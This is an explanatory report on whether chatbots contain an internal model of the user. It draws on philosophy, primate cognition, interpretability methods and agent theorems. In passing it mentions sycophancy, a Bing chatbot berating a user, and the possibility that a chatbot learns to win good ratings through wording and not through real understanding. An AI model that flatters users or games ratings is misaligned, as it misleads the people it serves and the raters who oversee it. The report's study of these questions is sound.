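# Do language models need an internal model of the user to grasp what the user expects?

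## What a user model is and what else could explain the behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large store of examples to continue text, and a chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model with further training in conversation. Chatbots often fit their answers to the user. A beginner may get a plain explanation, and a nervous writer may get some encouragement before the criticism. An *expectation* is what a user believes will happen or wants to receive. It differs from the user's opinions and from attributes such as age or occupation. A nurse, for example, may want the layman's explanation because she is tired. Researchers disagree about whether a chatbot can fit its answers to users without something inside the network that represents the user.

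Portuguese speakers usually have to choose a grammatical gender for whoever they address. *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) describes a dialogue in Portuguese in which ChatGPT used masculine forms for its user, even while helping her pick clothes for a formal event. When she mentioned that she was thinking of wearing a dress, ChatGPT switched to feminine forms. To her, it must have looked as though the chatbot had worked out who she was and how she expected it to address her.

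Viégas and Wattenberg guessed that the network held a state for the user's gender, that the word "dress" changed that state, and that the later sentences drew on it. But they also conceded that the switch to feminine forms was unsurprising even without such a state, because in the training text those forms tend to be used for people who talk about wearing a dress. They would expect the same from a giant Markov chain, a program that picks each word from counts of what followed similar words before.

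In current chatbots, the behaviour could also come from stored notes. ChatGPT now has a memory feature that writes short notes about a user and supplies them to the model as text in later conversations. It had no such feature at the time of the Portuguese dialogue, but today a feminine form might come from a note. Users may not know that the notes exist. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) counted 7,051 memory updates and traced only 4.64% of them to a direct command from the user; the system made the rest on its own. In the sample behind *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), 52% of ChatGPT's stored memories held psychological information about the user and 28% held personal data as defined by European data-protection law, while 84% had a direct basis in what the user had said. Such notes can make a chatbot seem very perceptive. They explain where the information came from but not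 what the network does with it, since they reach the network as more text.

Here, a *user model* is an internal state of an AI system that carries information about the current user, is used to produce the system's answer, and can be wrong about that user. A trace of the user's gender that has no effect on the answer does not qualify. Nor does a state that only registers the word "dress", because it can't be wrong about the user. If a man mentions a dress he is buying for his wife, the state still correctly registers the word. A *behaviour-based account* explains the chatbot's apparent understanding by learned responses to cues in the text, with no state that stands for the user. A memory profile meets all three conditions if the system is the whole product, which is one reason for experimenters to switch the feature off and study the network by itself.

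### From written records to a conjecture

The term "user model" is older than neural chatbots. In the dialogue systems of the 1980s and 1990s, it meant a record that programmers designed and the program consulted. Zukerman and Litman survey many of these systems in *Natural Language Processing and User Modeling*. One of the first, built by Wallis and Shortliffe in 1985, stored one number for the user's expertise and another for the level of detail the user preferred. It left simple reasoning steps out of its explanations for experts and left out detail for novices. A 1989 system by Cécile Paris recorded which concepts and objects a user already knew, and it told beginners how a device worked but told experts what its parts were. A system that advised migraine patients filled in its record from an electronic questionnaire about symptoms, habits, family history and medication. These programs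 clearly contained a user model, because a programmer could open the record, change a value and watch the explanation change.

People argued about whether programs needed a user model. In *Tailoring output to the user*, Sparck Jones (1989) asked whether a system should look for the person behind the typed words or treat the user as just his inputs. In her example, a user tells a repair adviser program that his freezer runs all the time, and when the program asks about the controller, he answers that the thermostat is OK. In this freezer, only the thermometer shows whether the thermostat works, so the user has either understood the mechanism and checked it properly or looked at the wrong part. A program with a user model might infer that he doesn't understand the mechanism and ask, "But did you look at the thermometer?" A program without one can ask what state the thermometer is in, which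 is a suitable question in either case and wouldn't insult the user.

Sparck Jones gave similar cases from gardening, libel law and warehouse shipping, and concluded that, "in a fundamental sense, the user is indeed his inputs". She still allowed a system to model facts its task depended on, such as the age of someone claiming a benefit. She objected to guesses about motives and competence, because there was little evidence for them and a mistake could be serious. This is an early behaviour-based argument, and the freezer example still holds up because a reply can look considerate when the program drew only on the typed words and its knowledge of freezers. Her point about limited evidence is weaker now, since a modern chatbot may have thousands of words from one user and has learned from an enormous amount of other people's writing.

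Viégas and Wattenberg applied the term to systems for which nobody had written a record of the user. They conjectured that neural chatbots develop a user model in training. Their evidence was indirect, since it came from other neural networks in which researchers had looked for readable representations and often found them. For example, a network that saw only transcripts of the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board. They said they had no specific evidence of a user model in any large system, and they acknowledged that a typical network may mix readable models with inscrutable memorised statistics. They wanted chatbots to display the user model on a dashboard, as a car displays its speed, and a group that included both of them later built one.

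The user model they had in mind covered more than age and country. It could include a judgement of the user, as when Microsoft's Bing chatbot told somebody, "You have not been a good user." It could also explain *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user rather than be accurate.

### Three meanings of "requires"

The claim that a chatbot needs a user model can mean at least three things, and people who seem to disagree about it are sometimes answering different questions.

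- **Logical necessity.** Could anything at all, however impractical, behave as if it grasped what users expect and yet have no user model?
- **Necessity for broad competence.** Must a system contain a user model if it copes with a wide variety of people and requests under realistic limits on memory and training? A recent theorem about general agents bears on this.
- **Presence in today's models.** Do the chatbots that people now use contain one, whatever some other design might manage without?

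A task may require an internal model in practice even if it doesn't logically require one, and whether a particular system has one is a separate question. Multiplication illustrates this. A printed table gives correct products for small numbers, so correct products do not logically require a procedure for multiplying. But a device that multiplies any two twenty-digit numbers needs a procedure in practice, because there are nearly 10^40 pairs, too many to store. Finding out whether a particular calculator uses a table, a procedure or both requires looking inside it.

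### A machine with every reply in store

The best-known argument about logical necessity is a thought experiment in Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He imagined every string of sentences that a person could type within an hour, a finite number because English has a finite vocabulary. A team keeps the strings that read as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, and records them on tape. A judge then converses with a machine that searches the tape. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge replies with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and so on for the hour.

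The machine can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because all the cleverness in its replies came from its programmers.

The team could also write replies in Portuguese that use masculine forms until the judge mentions a dress and feminine forms afterwards, or gentler replies for nervous writers. The machine would then adapt its answers to people as well as the team could, although no part of it would represent a person. It keeps track of its place in the stored conversations, but that place represents the exact words so far. Two conversations that reveal the same woman in different words lead to unrelated places on the tape.

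An obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. Block starts from an old estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words, supposes (arbitrarily, as he admits) that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences to the hour. An hour's conversation then has 10^1500 possible strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. That seems right as an answer about logical necessity, but a chatbot that runs on real hardware cannot store a separate reply for every conversation and has to reuse some of its machinery across many of them. The question about broad competence is whether that machinery includes anything like a model of the user, and the tape has no bearing on it.

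*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, disputes Block's conclusion about intelligence and locates the fault in the machine's linguistic behaviour instead of its inner processes. The disagreement matters less for user models, because a user model is by definition an internal state and Block's machine is built without one.

### The view that the right behaviour is enough

Some philosophers would reject that definition. Gilbert Ryle, whom Block quotes, held that having a disposition did not mean being in a particular state. A brittle glass is one that breaks easily, and brittleness is not an extra thing inside the glass that causes it to break. Michael Dummett, whom Block also quotes, would say that a robot knows a language if it behaves as speakers do, however different its mechanism. Daniel Dennett and Eric Schwitzgebel have more recently defended similar views of belief. Dennett holds,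 roughly, that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer predicts its behaviour reliably and over a wide range. According to Schwitzgebel, to believe something is mostly to be disposed to act and react as a believer would.

Applied to chatbots, this view implies that having a model of the user as a beginner just means treating the user as a beginner in all the appropriate ways: defining terms, going slowly, suggesting easy exercises and checking for the usual mistakes. The claim that competence requires a user model then becomes true almost by definition, and Block's machine would have a user model too.

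The dispositional view settles the dispute over the word, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to find the state and change it. Someone who wants to correct a chatbot's mistaken idea of her needs to know whether there is one thing to correct or a thousand separate habits, and a disposition can rest on either. The view is still useful because its standard covers many kinds of response. A chatbot that says "she" in Portuguese but gives the same user health advice meant for men does not, on this view, clearly take her for a woman, and Schwitzgebel's version allows for such in-between cases. Researchers can't distinguish an in-between case from a full one by examining only one kind of response.

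### Do chimpanzees read minds or behaviour?

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in apes for decades. A chimpanzee that acts as though it knows what a rival has seen may instead have learned what rivals do after they face in a certain direction.

The most influential evidence comes from chimpanzees competing for food. In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000), Hare, Call and colleagues put a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee on opposite sides of a room with two pieces of food in it. Dominants took nearly everything they could see and reach. Subordinates did better with food that only they could see, such as a piece on their own side of a barrier. The subordinate might have been watching where the dominant went, so in some trials the researchers gave it a small head start and made it choose before the dominant entered.

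In *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001) tested whether subordinate chimpanzees take account of what a dominant rival saw a moment ago, as well as what it sees now. An experimenter placed fruit on the subordinate's side of one of two cloth screens while the subordinate watched. The dominant either watched too (informed), sat behind a closed door (uninformed), or saw the fruit go behind one screen but missed its later move to the other (misinformed). Nine subordinates took part in 33 pairings, with 16 trials for each pair. They got more of the food when the dominant was uninformed or misinformed than in the matching trials with an informed rival. They also held back more often from an informed rival than from an uninformed one, but the corresponding difference for misinformed rivals was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, a dominant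 that had not seen the hiding replaced the one that had, and the subordinates adjusted their behaviour. In a third, subordinates chose between a piece the dominant had seen hidden and a piece it had not, and showed no consistent preference. The experimenters attributed this to the changed form of the competition.

Attempts to replicate the 2000 study have had mixed results. *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?* reports eight experiments in which the animals again obtained more hidden than visible food, but did not show the more telling result of the 2000 study, a preference for going after the hidden piece. In *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, Braeuer, Call and Tomasello found this preference again and concluded that it depends on the space in which the animals compete.

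Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, raised an objection that applies even if the result replicates perfectly. The subordinate chimpanzee might reason that the dominant faced the food, therefore saw it, therefore knows where it is, and so will go for it. But it could make the same prediction without the middle steps, by reasoning that the dominant faced the food and so will go for it. Anyone who infers a mental state from behaviour must first notice the behaviour, and the behaviour already supports the prediction. Swapping the dominant doesn't rule this out, because the subordinate need only remember which rival was there and facing the food. In their view, better controls won't rule it out either, as long as the animal has had a chance to learn about the cue.

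They wrote that everyone agrees chimpanzees have *intervening variables*, internal states between what the animal perceives and what it does, rather than bare links between stimulus and response. For Andrews (2005), the remaining issue is whether any of the categories apes use are psychological. According to The Open University's *Chimpanzees’ understanding of perception and knowledge*, Call and Tomasello answer that behavioural rules might explain any one of the food studies, but that the studies taken together are strong evidence that chimpanzees understand seeing and knowing. That is a reasonable reply to someone who invents a new rule for each experiment, but it is weaker against Povinelli and Vonk, who credit the animal with general categories of behaviour from the start.

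In 1998, Cecilia Heyes suggested a way around the problem, later known as the goggles test. Povinelli and Vonk describe a version with two buckets. A chimpanzee puts a red bucket over her head and cannot see, then puts on a blue one and can. Later she meets two people wearing these buckets and can beg from either. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she can hardly be following a rule about how people in blue buckets behave, because the colours are arbitrary and she has never watched anyone act with either bucket on.

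In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), Kano, Krupenye and colleagues showed 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans a white cloth screen. For 23 of the apes the cloth was opaque, and for the other 24 it was a mesh they could see through from close up. From a distance the two looked the same. All the apes then watched the same film, in which an actor sees an object go into one of two boxes and hurries behind the screen. While he is there, another character moves the object to the other box and then carries it off. The actor comes back and reaches between the boxes for six seconds.

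An ape that thinks the actor saw nothing should expect him to try the first box. The apes with experience of the opaque cloth did look longer at that box, while the others showed no preference (p = 0.033 for the difference between groups). The result is modest, since only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box during the reach, and the direction of their first glance did not differ between the groups. Kano and colleagues also could not exclude the possibility that the apes learned whether the cloth blocks a line of sight, and then applied a rule they already had about what agents do when their line of sight is blocked. Even so, the simpler rule that agents search where they last saw a thing cannot explain why the two groups reacted differently to identical footage.

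Povinelli and Vonk's objection applies especially strongly to a chatbot, because it receives only text and its training has exposed it to the habits of a vast number of writers. Any cue that leads it to represent the user as a beginner could have led straight to the simple answer. A test like the one with the coloured buckets would need a cue whose meaning the chatbot could not have learned from its training text. For example, an experimenter might say at the start of a conversation that new staff at an invented company carry a grey badge, and much later have a user mention only that her badge is grey. If the chatbot then gave simpler explanations, a habit attached to grey badges could not be responsible, though a general habit of applying stated rules still might be.

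### Many cues, one state, many responses

In the 1990s, the primatologist Andrew Whiten used the idea of an intervening variable to propose that an animal reads minds in a useful sense when it combines many different observable signs into a single state, such as "he knows where the food is", and uses that state to guide many different actions. A shared state can require fewer links. Connecting each of four signs directly to each of five actions takes 4 × 5 = 20 links, but connecting every sign to one state and that state to every action takes only 4 + 5 = 9.

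The shared arrangement needs fewer links, but that alone proves little about a network with billions of parameters, which has ample room for twenty. It is more useful to compare what each arrangement predicts about new cases. If a fifth cue is added, the shared arrangement needs only one new link to connect it to all five responses, while the direct arrangement has to learn each response to it separately.

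So a state counts as a user model if many different cues feed into it and it drives many different responses. For the Portuguese user, the cues might be a dress, a first name, a remark about her pregnancy or a plain statement that she is a woman. The responses would include grammatical gender, the clothes ChatGPT suggests, the health advice it gives and the pronoun it uses when she asks for a story about herself in the third person. Viégas and Wattenberg recommend this last check to English speakers.

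Povinelli and Vonk's caution applies here too, because a shared state might represent something other than the user, such as "women's clothing is the topic" or "this is informal text". The example of the man who buys a dress for his wife helps to distinguish these possibilities, since a state that tracks the topic will treat the two shoppers alike, while one that tracks the user should not. Real networks may also meet the criterion only in part, with a shared state behind some responses and separate habits behind others.

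### How researchers look inside a network

Behaviour can show that a shared state is likely, but researchers have to look inside the network to find one. Current chatbots are *transformers*, which pass each word or word fragment of a text through a stack of layers. The list of numbers that the network computes at a given layer and position in the text is an *activation*. Each layer reads from a running sum of activations, called the *residual stream*, and adds its own contribution to it. In the Persuasion interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the computer scientist David Bau divides the work into two questions: what information a network holds, and which of it the network uses. Researchers use probes to study the first question, and steering and patching to study the second.

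A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a fact from a network's activations. Researchers collect conversations in which they know, for example, whether the user is an expert. They record the activation $h$ at one layer at the end of each conversation, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for experts and negative for novices. Then they test the probe on new conversations. A high score means that the information is present in the activations and easy to extract, but not that the network ever extracts it. The network computes its activations from the text, so anything obvious in the text will probably leave a trace, and a probe for expertise may just be detecting jargon.

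Researchers can compare a probe with a *text baseline*, a classifier that gets the same conversations and labels but sees only the words. The baseline can be as simple as a classifier that uses word counts or as strong as another language model. Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time. If a word-count baseline is right 88% of the time, the probe provides almost no evidence that the network has done more than read the words. If the baseline is right only 60% of the time, the network has combined the words in some way that word counts miss. A weak baseline can therefore make a probe's result look more significant than it is. A tie doesn't rule out a user model, because a user model also has to get its information from the text.

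*Steering* changes the activations during generation. Researchers choose a direction $v$, often the average activation for experts minus the average for novices, and replace the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the answers to the same prompt become more technical, the direction can influence the output. It is less certain that the network relies on this direction in ordinary use, since a large $\alpha$ may produce activations that no real conversation would. The direction may also represent a technical style and nothing about the user. It helps to compare the effect with that of a random direction of equal length, and to check several unrelated responses.

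*Activation patching* avoids artificial values by copying real ones. The researcher runs the network on two prompts that differ in one detail, for example "I am a nurse" and "I am a plumber", followed by the same question about a medicine. She then copies the activation at one layer and position from the nurse run into the plumber run and checks whether the answer moves towards the one from the nurse run. If it does, information that makes the two answers differ passes through that spot. This need not be a user model, since a patch at the word "nurse" in an early layer may only swap the word, and one just before the output may only swap the answer. An activation between these two points is better evidence if patching it shifts many different answers. A patch that has no effect is hard to interpret, because the network may keep the same information in several places.

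### What the accounts predict

The table shows each account in its pure form, although a single chatbot may well combine them. In the column "The user changes", the request has the same wording but comes from a different person, and something earlier in the conversation indicates this. That indication is necessary because no account predicts a different answer when the entire input is identical.

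| Account | The wording changes, the user does not | The user changes, the wording of the request does not | Researchers edit the internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state stands for the user | The fit to the user stays the same across paraphrases and new cues | The answer changes in every respect that depends on the user | Many different responses change together, as if another person had asked |
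| Learned responses to cues in the text | The answer drifts with vocabulary, spelling and tone | The answer follows the cues in the request, and changes only where training tied the earlier cue to this kind of response | No single edit does it; each changes one habit, or the style in general |
| A written profile in the prompt | The fit stays the same, even if the message contains no cues | The answer still suits the person in the notes, unless the conversation overrides them | Rewriting the notes changes the answers; an edit inside the network tests how it uses them |

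## The argument that a competent assistant must contain a model of its user

If no system could serve many kinds of people well without a user model, then every good chatbot would contain one, and experimenters would only have to find it. An old argument of this kind, about control in general, comes from cybernetics, the study of how machines and animals regulate themselves and their surroundings.

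### Every good regulator

A regulator is anything that keeps outcomes steady despite disturbances. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, use the example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird's angle, the wind and the light vary, and the regulator is whatever in the hunter's brain adjusts the shot. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes, $H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k)\log p(z_k)$, which is zero when the outcome is always the same. They prove that the simplest regulator that minimizes this entropy follows a fixed rule, which assigns one action to each state of the system.

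The proof starts with a regulator that, in some state of the system, sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome $z_1$ and sometimes one that leads to $z_2$. This regulator isn't optimal, because it could make the outcomes less varied by shifting some probability towards whichever of the two is already more common. An optimal regulator's actions in a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them. This leaves a rule that gives one action for each state. Conant and Ashby call this rule a model because the regulator's actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". They concede that other optimal regulators need not be models, though these would be needlessly complex.

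The theorem proves much less than its title suggests. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the AI researcher johnswentworth (2021) wrote that it "may be the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen". Making a model usually means reconstructing a system's parts and workings from limited information, which the theorem doesn't require. A thermostat, the typical regulator in *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, counts as a model if it turns the heating on below 18 degrees. The proof also lets the regulator respond directly to the system's state, whereas a chatbot has access only to the user's messages.

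Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, defend the intuition in another way. They prove that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates roughly as a Bayesian would. But the observer doesn't have to adopt this interpretation, and the environment in it may be one the observer has imagined. Like Dennett's view of belief, the result does not establish whether the system contains a state that someone could find and change.

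### Reading a model off an agent's choices

A more recent theorem, by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) in *General agents contain world models*, uses a much stricter definition of a model. They object that Conant and Ashby's rule could assign the same action to every state and still count as a model. They require a *world model* to be predictive and define it as an approximation of the transition probabilities $P_{ss'}(a)$, the probabilities that the environment moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$.

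The argument assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the transition probabilities stay the same over time and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and is deterministic, so the same history and goal always produce the same action. It assumes nothing about the agent's training, architecture or rationality.

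The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states now, at the next step, or eventually. These goals can form a sequence, which the agent must achieve in order. The number of sub-goals in a sequence is its *depth*. A composite goal offers a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine, through a series of steps that must each succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. The robot must judge which is more likely to work.

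Competence means that, for every composite goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best chance that any agent could have. If the best possible chance is 80% and the failure rate $\delta$ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. Let $p$ be any one of the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that for $n > 1$ the choices of such an agent determine an estimate $\hat{p}$ with

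$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

When $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, they give the scaling of the error as $O(\delta/\sqrt{n}) + O(1/n)$.

With $\delta = 0.1$ and a true probability of 0.5, the bound on the error is about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. Even an agent that usually fails must have learned an accurate model if it stays within its allowed failure rate on deep enough goals. Rare events are an exception. For a true probability of 0.01, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent's model may give the event a probability of zero.

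To recover the model, an observer offers the agent a series of bets. The agent might be an assistant whose whole environment is one learner. Whenever the learner is confused and the assistant gives an example, the learner understands with probability 0.7. The assistant must do this ten times, and with its first move it commits to one of two goals, either that the example works at most $r$ times or that it works more than $r$ times. The observer offers this choice for every $r$ from 0 to 10.

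When $r$ is 6, "more than 6" has a 65% chance and "at most 6" has 35%. When $r$ is 7, "at most 7" has a 62% chance. A perfect agent therefore switches from "more than" to "at most" at 7. An observer who sees the switch can work out that the probability lies between about 0.65 and 0.74, without having met the learner. More tries per bet would narrow the range. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, where the two chances are nearly equal, so the error also depends on $\delta$.

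The proof needs the agent to be competent at only about $n$ goals of this sort, a tiny fraction of those the theorem covers. Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

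### One-turn exchanges

The argument does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. If an agent must reach its goal immediately after its first action, it only needs to know which action is most likely to work. Suppose an example helps a confused learner 70% of the time and a definition helps 40% of the time. Giving the example is the best choice, but it would also be the best choice if the figures were 99% and 2%. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract even a rough estimate of a transition probability from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for these one-step goals.

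A chatbot can handle many exchanges well without predicting how the person would react to a series of replies. For example, somebody asks for a recipe in metric units, gets it and leaves. A chatbot that tutors the same student for a month is closer to the agents in the theorem.

However, the exemption covers only knowledge of how a user will change in response to what the chatbot does. Even a one-turn assistant may need to know which user it is answering, because a novice and an expert may need different answers to the same question.

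### Knowing how users react and knowing this user

That points to a gap between the theorem and the claim about user models. A transition function is general knowledge, for instance that novices tend to get lost when an explanation is full of jargon, whereas a user model is about the current user. A doctor may know how people with and without diabetes respond to sugar without knowing whether her patient has diabetes. Richens and colleagues deliberately exclude representations of the current state alone from what they call a "world model", and the agent in their theorem doesn't have to infer the state because it observes it directly.

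The assumption that every state is reachable from every other also fits people poorly. No series of replies will turn a sixty-year-old into a twenty-year-old, or an expert back into a novice. One could repair this by letting each user leave and another arrive, but then the deep goals would span many users, and nobody asks a chatbot to pursue goals like that.

It is also unclear where the model is. In the example of the learner, the observer got the estimate of 0.7 from the point in a series of eleven questions where the agent's answer changed. An agent with eleven stored answers would have given the observer the same estimate, although nothing in it represents 0.7. Richens and colleagues claim that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but they make no claim about how the agent uses it. Since a network's choices depend on its activations, the information has to be somewhere in the network.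 But it may be scattered across many separate habits, as we would expect if a behaviour-based account were right.

So the theorem is strong evidence that an agent must know something about how its environment works to handle long and varied tasks. If that environment consists largely of people, the agent must know a good deal about people. But this does not show that the agent forms an internal state representing the particular person it is talking to.

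### When the agent sees only part of the state

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn when it can't see everything, as is always the case with a user. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends their theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments the agent sees only in part, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. The result holds even if all the states look the same to the agent.

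The theorem depends on the goals being about the true states of the environment. After the opening bet, an optimal agent in this proof can move at random. It will eventually have taken the right action in the right state often enough, even without detecting that it has. Only the opening bet requires skill, and that bet depends on the transition probability. If the goals are instead about what the agent observes, the theorem can fail. When every state produces the same observation, an agent can be optimal for such goals even if it has no information about the environment.

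For a chatbot, this is the difference between the goals "the user understands" and "the user writes that she understands". Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and those ratings are observed. A chatbot could in principle become excellent at getting good ratings by learning which words lead to them, and this might require less knowledge of the raters than Cifuentes's version of the theorem suggests.

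Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, states the goals in terms of observations and comes closer to requiring a user model. His agents bet on whether an event will follow a series of actions, and he asks what they must remember to bet well. Suppose two conversations end with the same question, "How do I fix this?", but earlier messages suggest an expert in one and a beginner in the other. The agent bets on whether the user will call a plain explanation too basic, which has an 80% chance of happening in the first conversation and a 20% chance in the second. An agent that remembers the difference can win 80% of its bets in both, by betting yes in the first and no in the second. An agent that remembers both conversations identically has to bet the same way in both, so it wins 50% on average and falls short of the best possible result by $1 - 0.5/0.8 = 37.5\%$.

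Nayebi proves this in general. Take bets for which the chance is at least $\frac{1}{2}+\gamma$ after one history and at most $\frac{1}{2}-\gamma$ after the other. If the agent's memory merges the two histories in a fraction $q$ of the cases tested, its average shortfall is at least

$$\frac{q\,c(\gamma)}{2}, \qquad c(\gamma) = \frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

In the example, $\gamma$ is 0.3 and $q$ is 1, which gives 37.5% again. The bet can be about what the user writes next, so the result applies to one-turn exchanges. It also covers agents that choose at random and do well only on average.

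The result applies only to distinctions that the tasks test. If no task depends on whether the user is an expert, a perfectly competent agent can ignore that distinction. Even when tasks do test it, an even-money bet shows only which side the agent favours. Nayebi constructs environments that have different probabilities but the same best answer to every even-money bet. To recover the probability, an observer has to offer the agent a choice between a bet on the event and a lottery with known odds, and vary those odds.

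The biggest limitation for the claim about user models is that an agent can satisfy the theorem by remembering everything. A transformer can look back at every earlier message in the conversation, so it need not merge any two histories. Block's tape doesn't merge them either. Nayebi rules out a memory that loses something important, but a full transcript loses nothing. He derives a particular form of memory only by also assuming that the agent draws no distinctions beyond those its decisions need. Under that assumption, any two successful agents have the same memory states, apart from their labels.

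johnswentworth had proposed a similar repair for the older theorem. The regulator must write down what it has learned before it finds out which of many tasks it will face, and it has limited room for its notes. If the tasks are varied enough, the shortest notes that serve for all of them record how probable each hidden state is. In both arguments, it is the limit on memory that pushes the agent towards a model.

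### The expert and the novice

A small example shows what a limited memory would contain. A user is either an expert or a novice, each with probability 0.5, and their type doesn't change. Each message contains jargon with probability 0.8 if the user is an expert and 0.3 if the user is a novice. Given the user's type, the messages are independent. The chatbot sees the messages but not the type.

A message with jargon multiplies the odds in favour of "expert" by $0.8/0.3 = 8/3$. A message without jargon multiplies them by $0.2/0.7 = 2/7$. The odds start at 1, so after jargon, jargon and no jargon they are

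$$\frac{8}{3}\times\frac{8}{3}\times\frac{2}{7} = \frac{128}{63} \approx 2.03,$$

and the probability that the user is an expert is $2.03/3.03$, or about 0.67. A probability distribution over hidden states, given everything observed so far, is called a *belief state*. *Belief Memory* (2026) applies the idea to the memory of language-model agents and gives the user's preference as an example of a hidden state. It criticises existing memory systems because they store firm conclusions. A note that said "the user is an expert" after these three messages would leave out a one-in-three chance that the user is a novice.

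After ten messages there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible histories. Their order doesn't affect the odds, so only the number of messages that contain jargon matters, and that has 11 possible values. After thirty messages there are more than a billion histories but only 31 counts. A transformer can keep the whole transcript, but it can't learn a separate response to each of a billion transcripts. It does far better to compute a summary and respond to that.

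Compression favours a summary state in this example, but it doesn't favour one that represents the user over one that represents the text. For ten messages, the probability of "expert" is 0.20 if five contain jargon, 0.71 if six do and 0.96 if seven do. Each count corresponds to a different probability, so either can be computed from the other. A network that stores a belief about the user would therefore behave identically to one that counts messages containing jargon, and a probe could read the probability from either.

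A belief about the user begins to differ from a jargon count when there is a second kind of cue. Suppose that experts attach an error log to their first message with probability 0.8 and novices with probability 0.3, independently of the jargon. Ann uses jargon in two of three messages and attaches no log. Ben uses it in one of three and attaches a log. The odds that each is an expert are $(8/3)^2 \times (2/7)^2 \approx 0.58$, which is a probability of 0.37. The belief is therefore the same for Ann and Ben, even though their jargon counts are 2 and 1.

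A model that only kept a general tally of technical cues would pass this test too, since each case contains two. A test can distinguish a tally from a belief about the user's expertise only if the cues differ in strength. If experts attached logs half the time and novices only 5% of the time, a log would multiply the odds that the user is an expert by 10, more than the factor of about 7 from two messages with jargon. A model with a belief about expertise would weight the log accordingly, while a model keeping a tally would count it as one more cue.

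A second kind of response is also needed, because even a well-weighted state might affect only how technical the wording is. Suppose the chatbot must also decide whether to warn the user before a command that deletes files. An unnecessary warning takes an expert a few seconds to read, but a novice who isn't warned could lose her work. The chatbot might therefore sensibly use technical terms when the probability of "expert" is above 0.5, but leave out the warning only when it is above 0.95. In a ten-message conversation without logs, the wording should change at six messages with jargon and the warning should disappear at seven. For a single state to produce both changes, it must hold a degree of belief rather than just the label "expert" or "novice".

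Another variation tests whether the state is about the user. A user pastes in a paragraph from her colleague and asks what it means. Her message contains more technical words, but the probability that she is an expert should, if anything, go down. This is the expert-or-novice version of the example of the man who buys a dress for his wife. It applies the requirement of many cues, one state and many responses to a case where we can calculate the right answer.

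A network could also reproduce all of this with separate habits, each linking one cue to one response, and with two cues and two responses it needs only four. The example also simplifies what a user wants, since some experts would prefer a plain answer. The same calculation works for the hidden state "wants a technical answer", but jargon is weaker evidence of that than of expertise. Experiments can test whether real chatbots encode a user's expertise, and this report discusses them later in connection with sycophancy.

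### Belief states in small transformers

Transformers can learn to compute belief states without being explicitly trained to. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from artificial processes with hidden states. Because they had designed the processes, they could calculate the correct belief state after any sequence and compare it with the network's activations.

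One of these processes, called Mess3, has three hidden states. A belief about which state it is in is a set of three probabilities that add up to 1, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The correct beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal pattern. Shai and colleagues recorded the residual stream at every position for all inputs. They then looked for a linear projection, a flat two-dimensional view of the activations, that matched the pattern, and found one that resembled it closely. Closer matches went with better prediction of the next symbol.

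This is better evidence of a belief than the expert-or-novice example could provide. The hidden state of Mess3 changes as the sequence goes on, so older symbols gradually lose their value as evidence and the order of the symbols matters. A simple tally would not produce the fractal. The transformers also formed a summary even though they could look back at the whole text, which bears on the objection that this ability makes a summary unnecessary.

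However, the projection is a kind of probe, so the match doesn't show whether the network uses that part of its activations to predict the next symbol. The processes were also tiny, and everything about them could be inferred from the symbols. In ordinary text, the hidden state that helps predict the next word might be the writer's expertise, but it might equally be the topic or the kind of document.

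Large chatbots are harder to test in this way. Nobody can list the hidden states behind the text they learned from, so researchers can't calculate the correct belief state and compare it with the chatbot's activations. They can, however, choose one fact about the user, such as age or education, label conversations with it, and look for that fact alone in the activations.

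## Probes that read a user's age, gender, education and class

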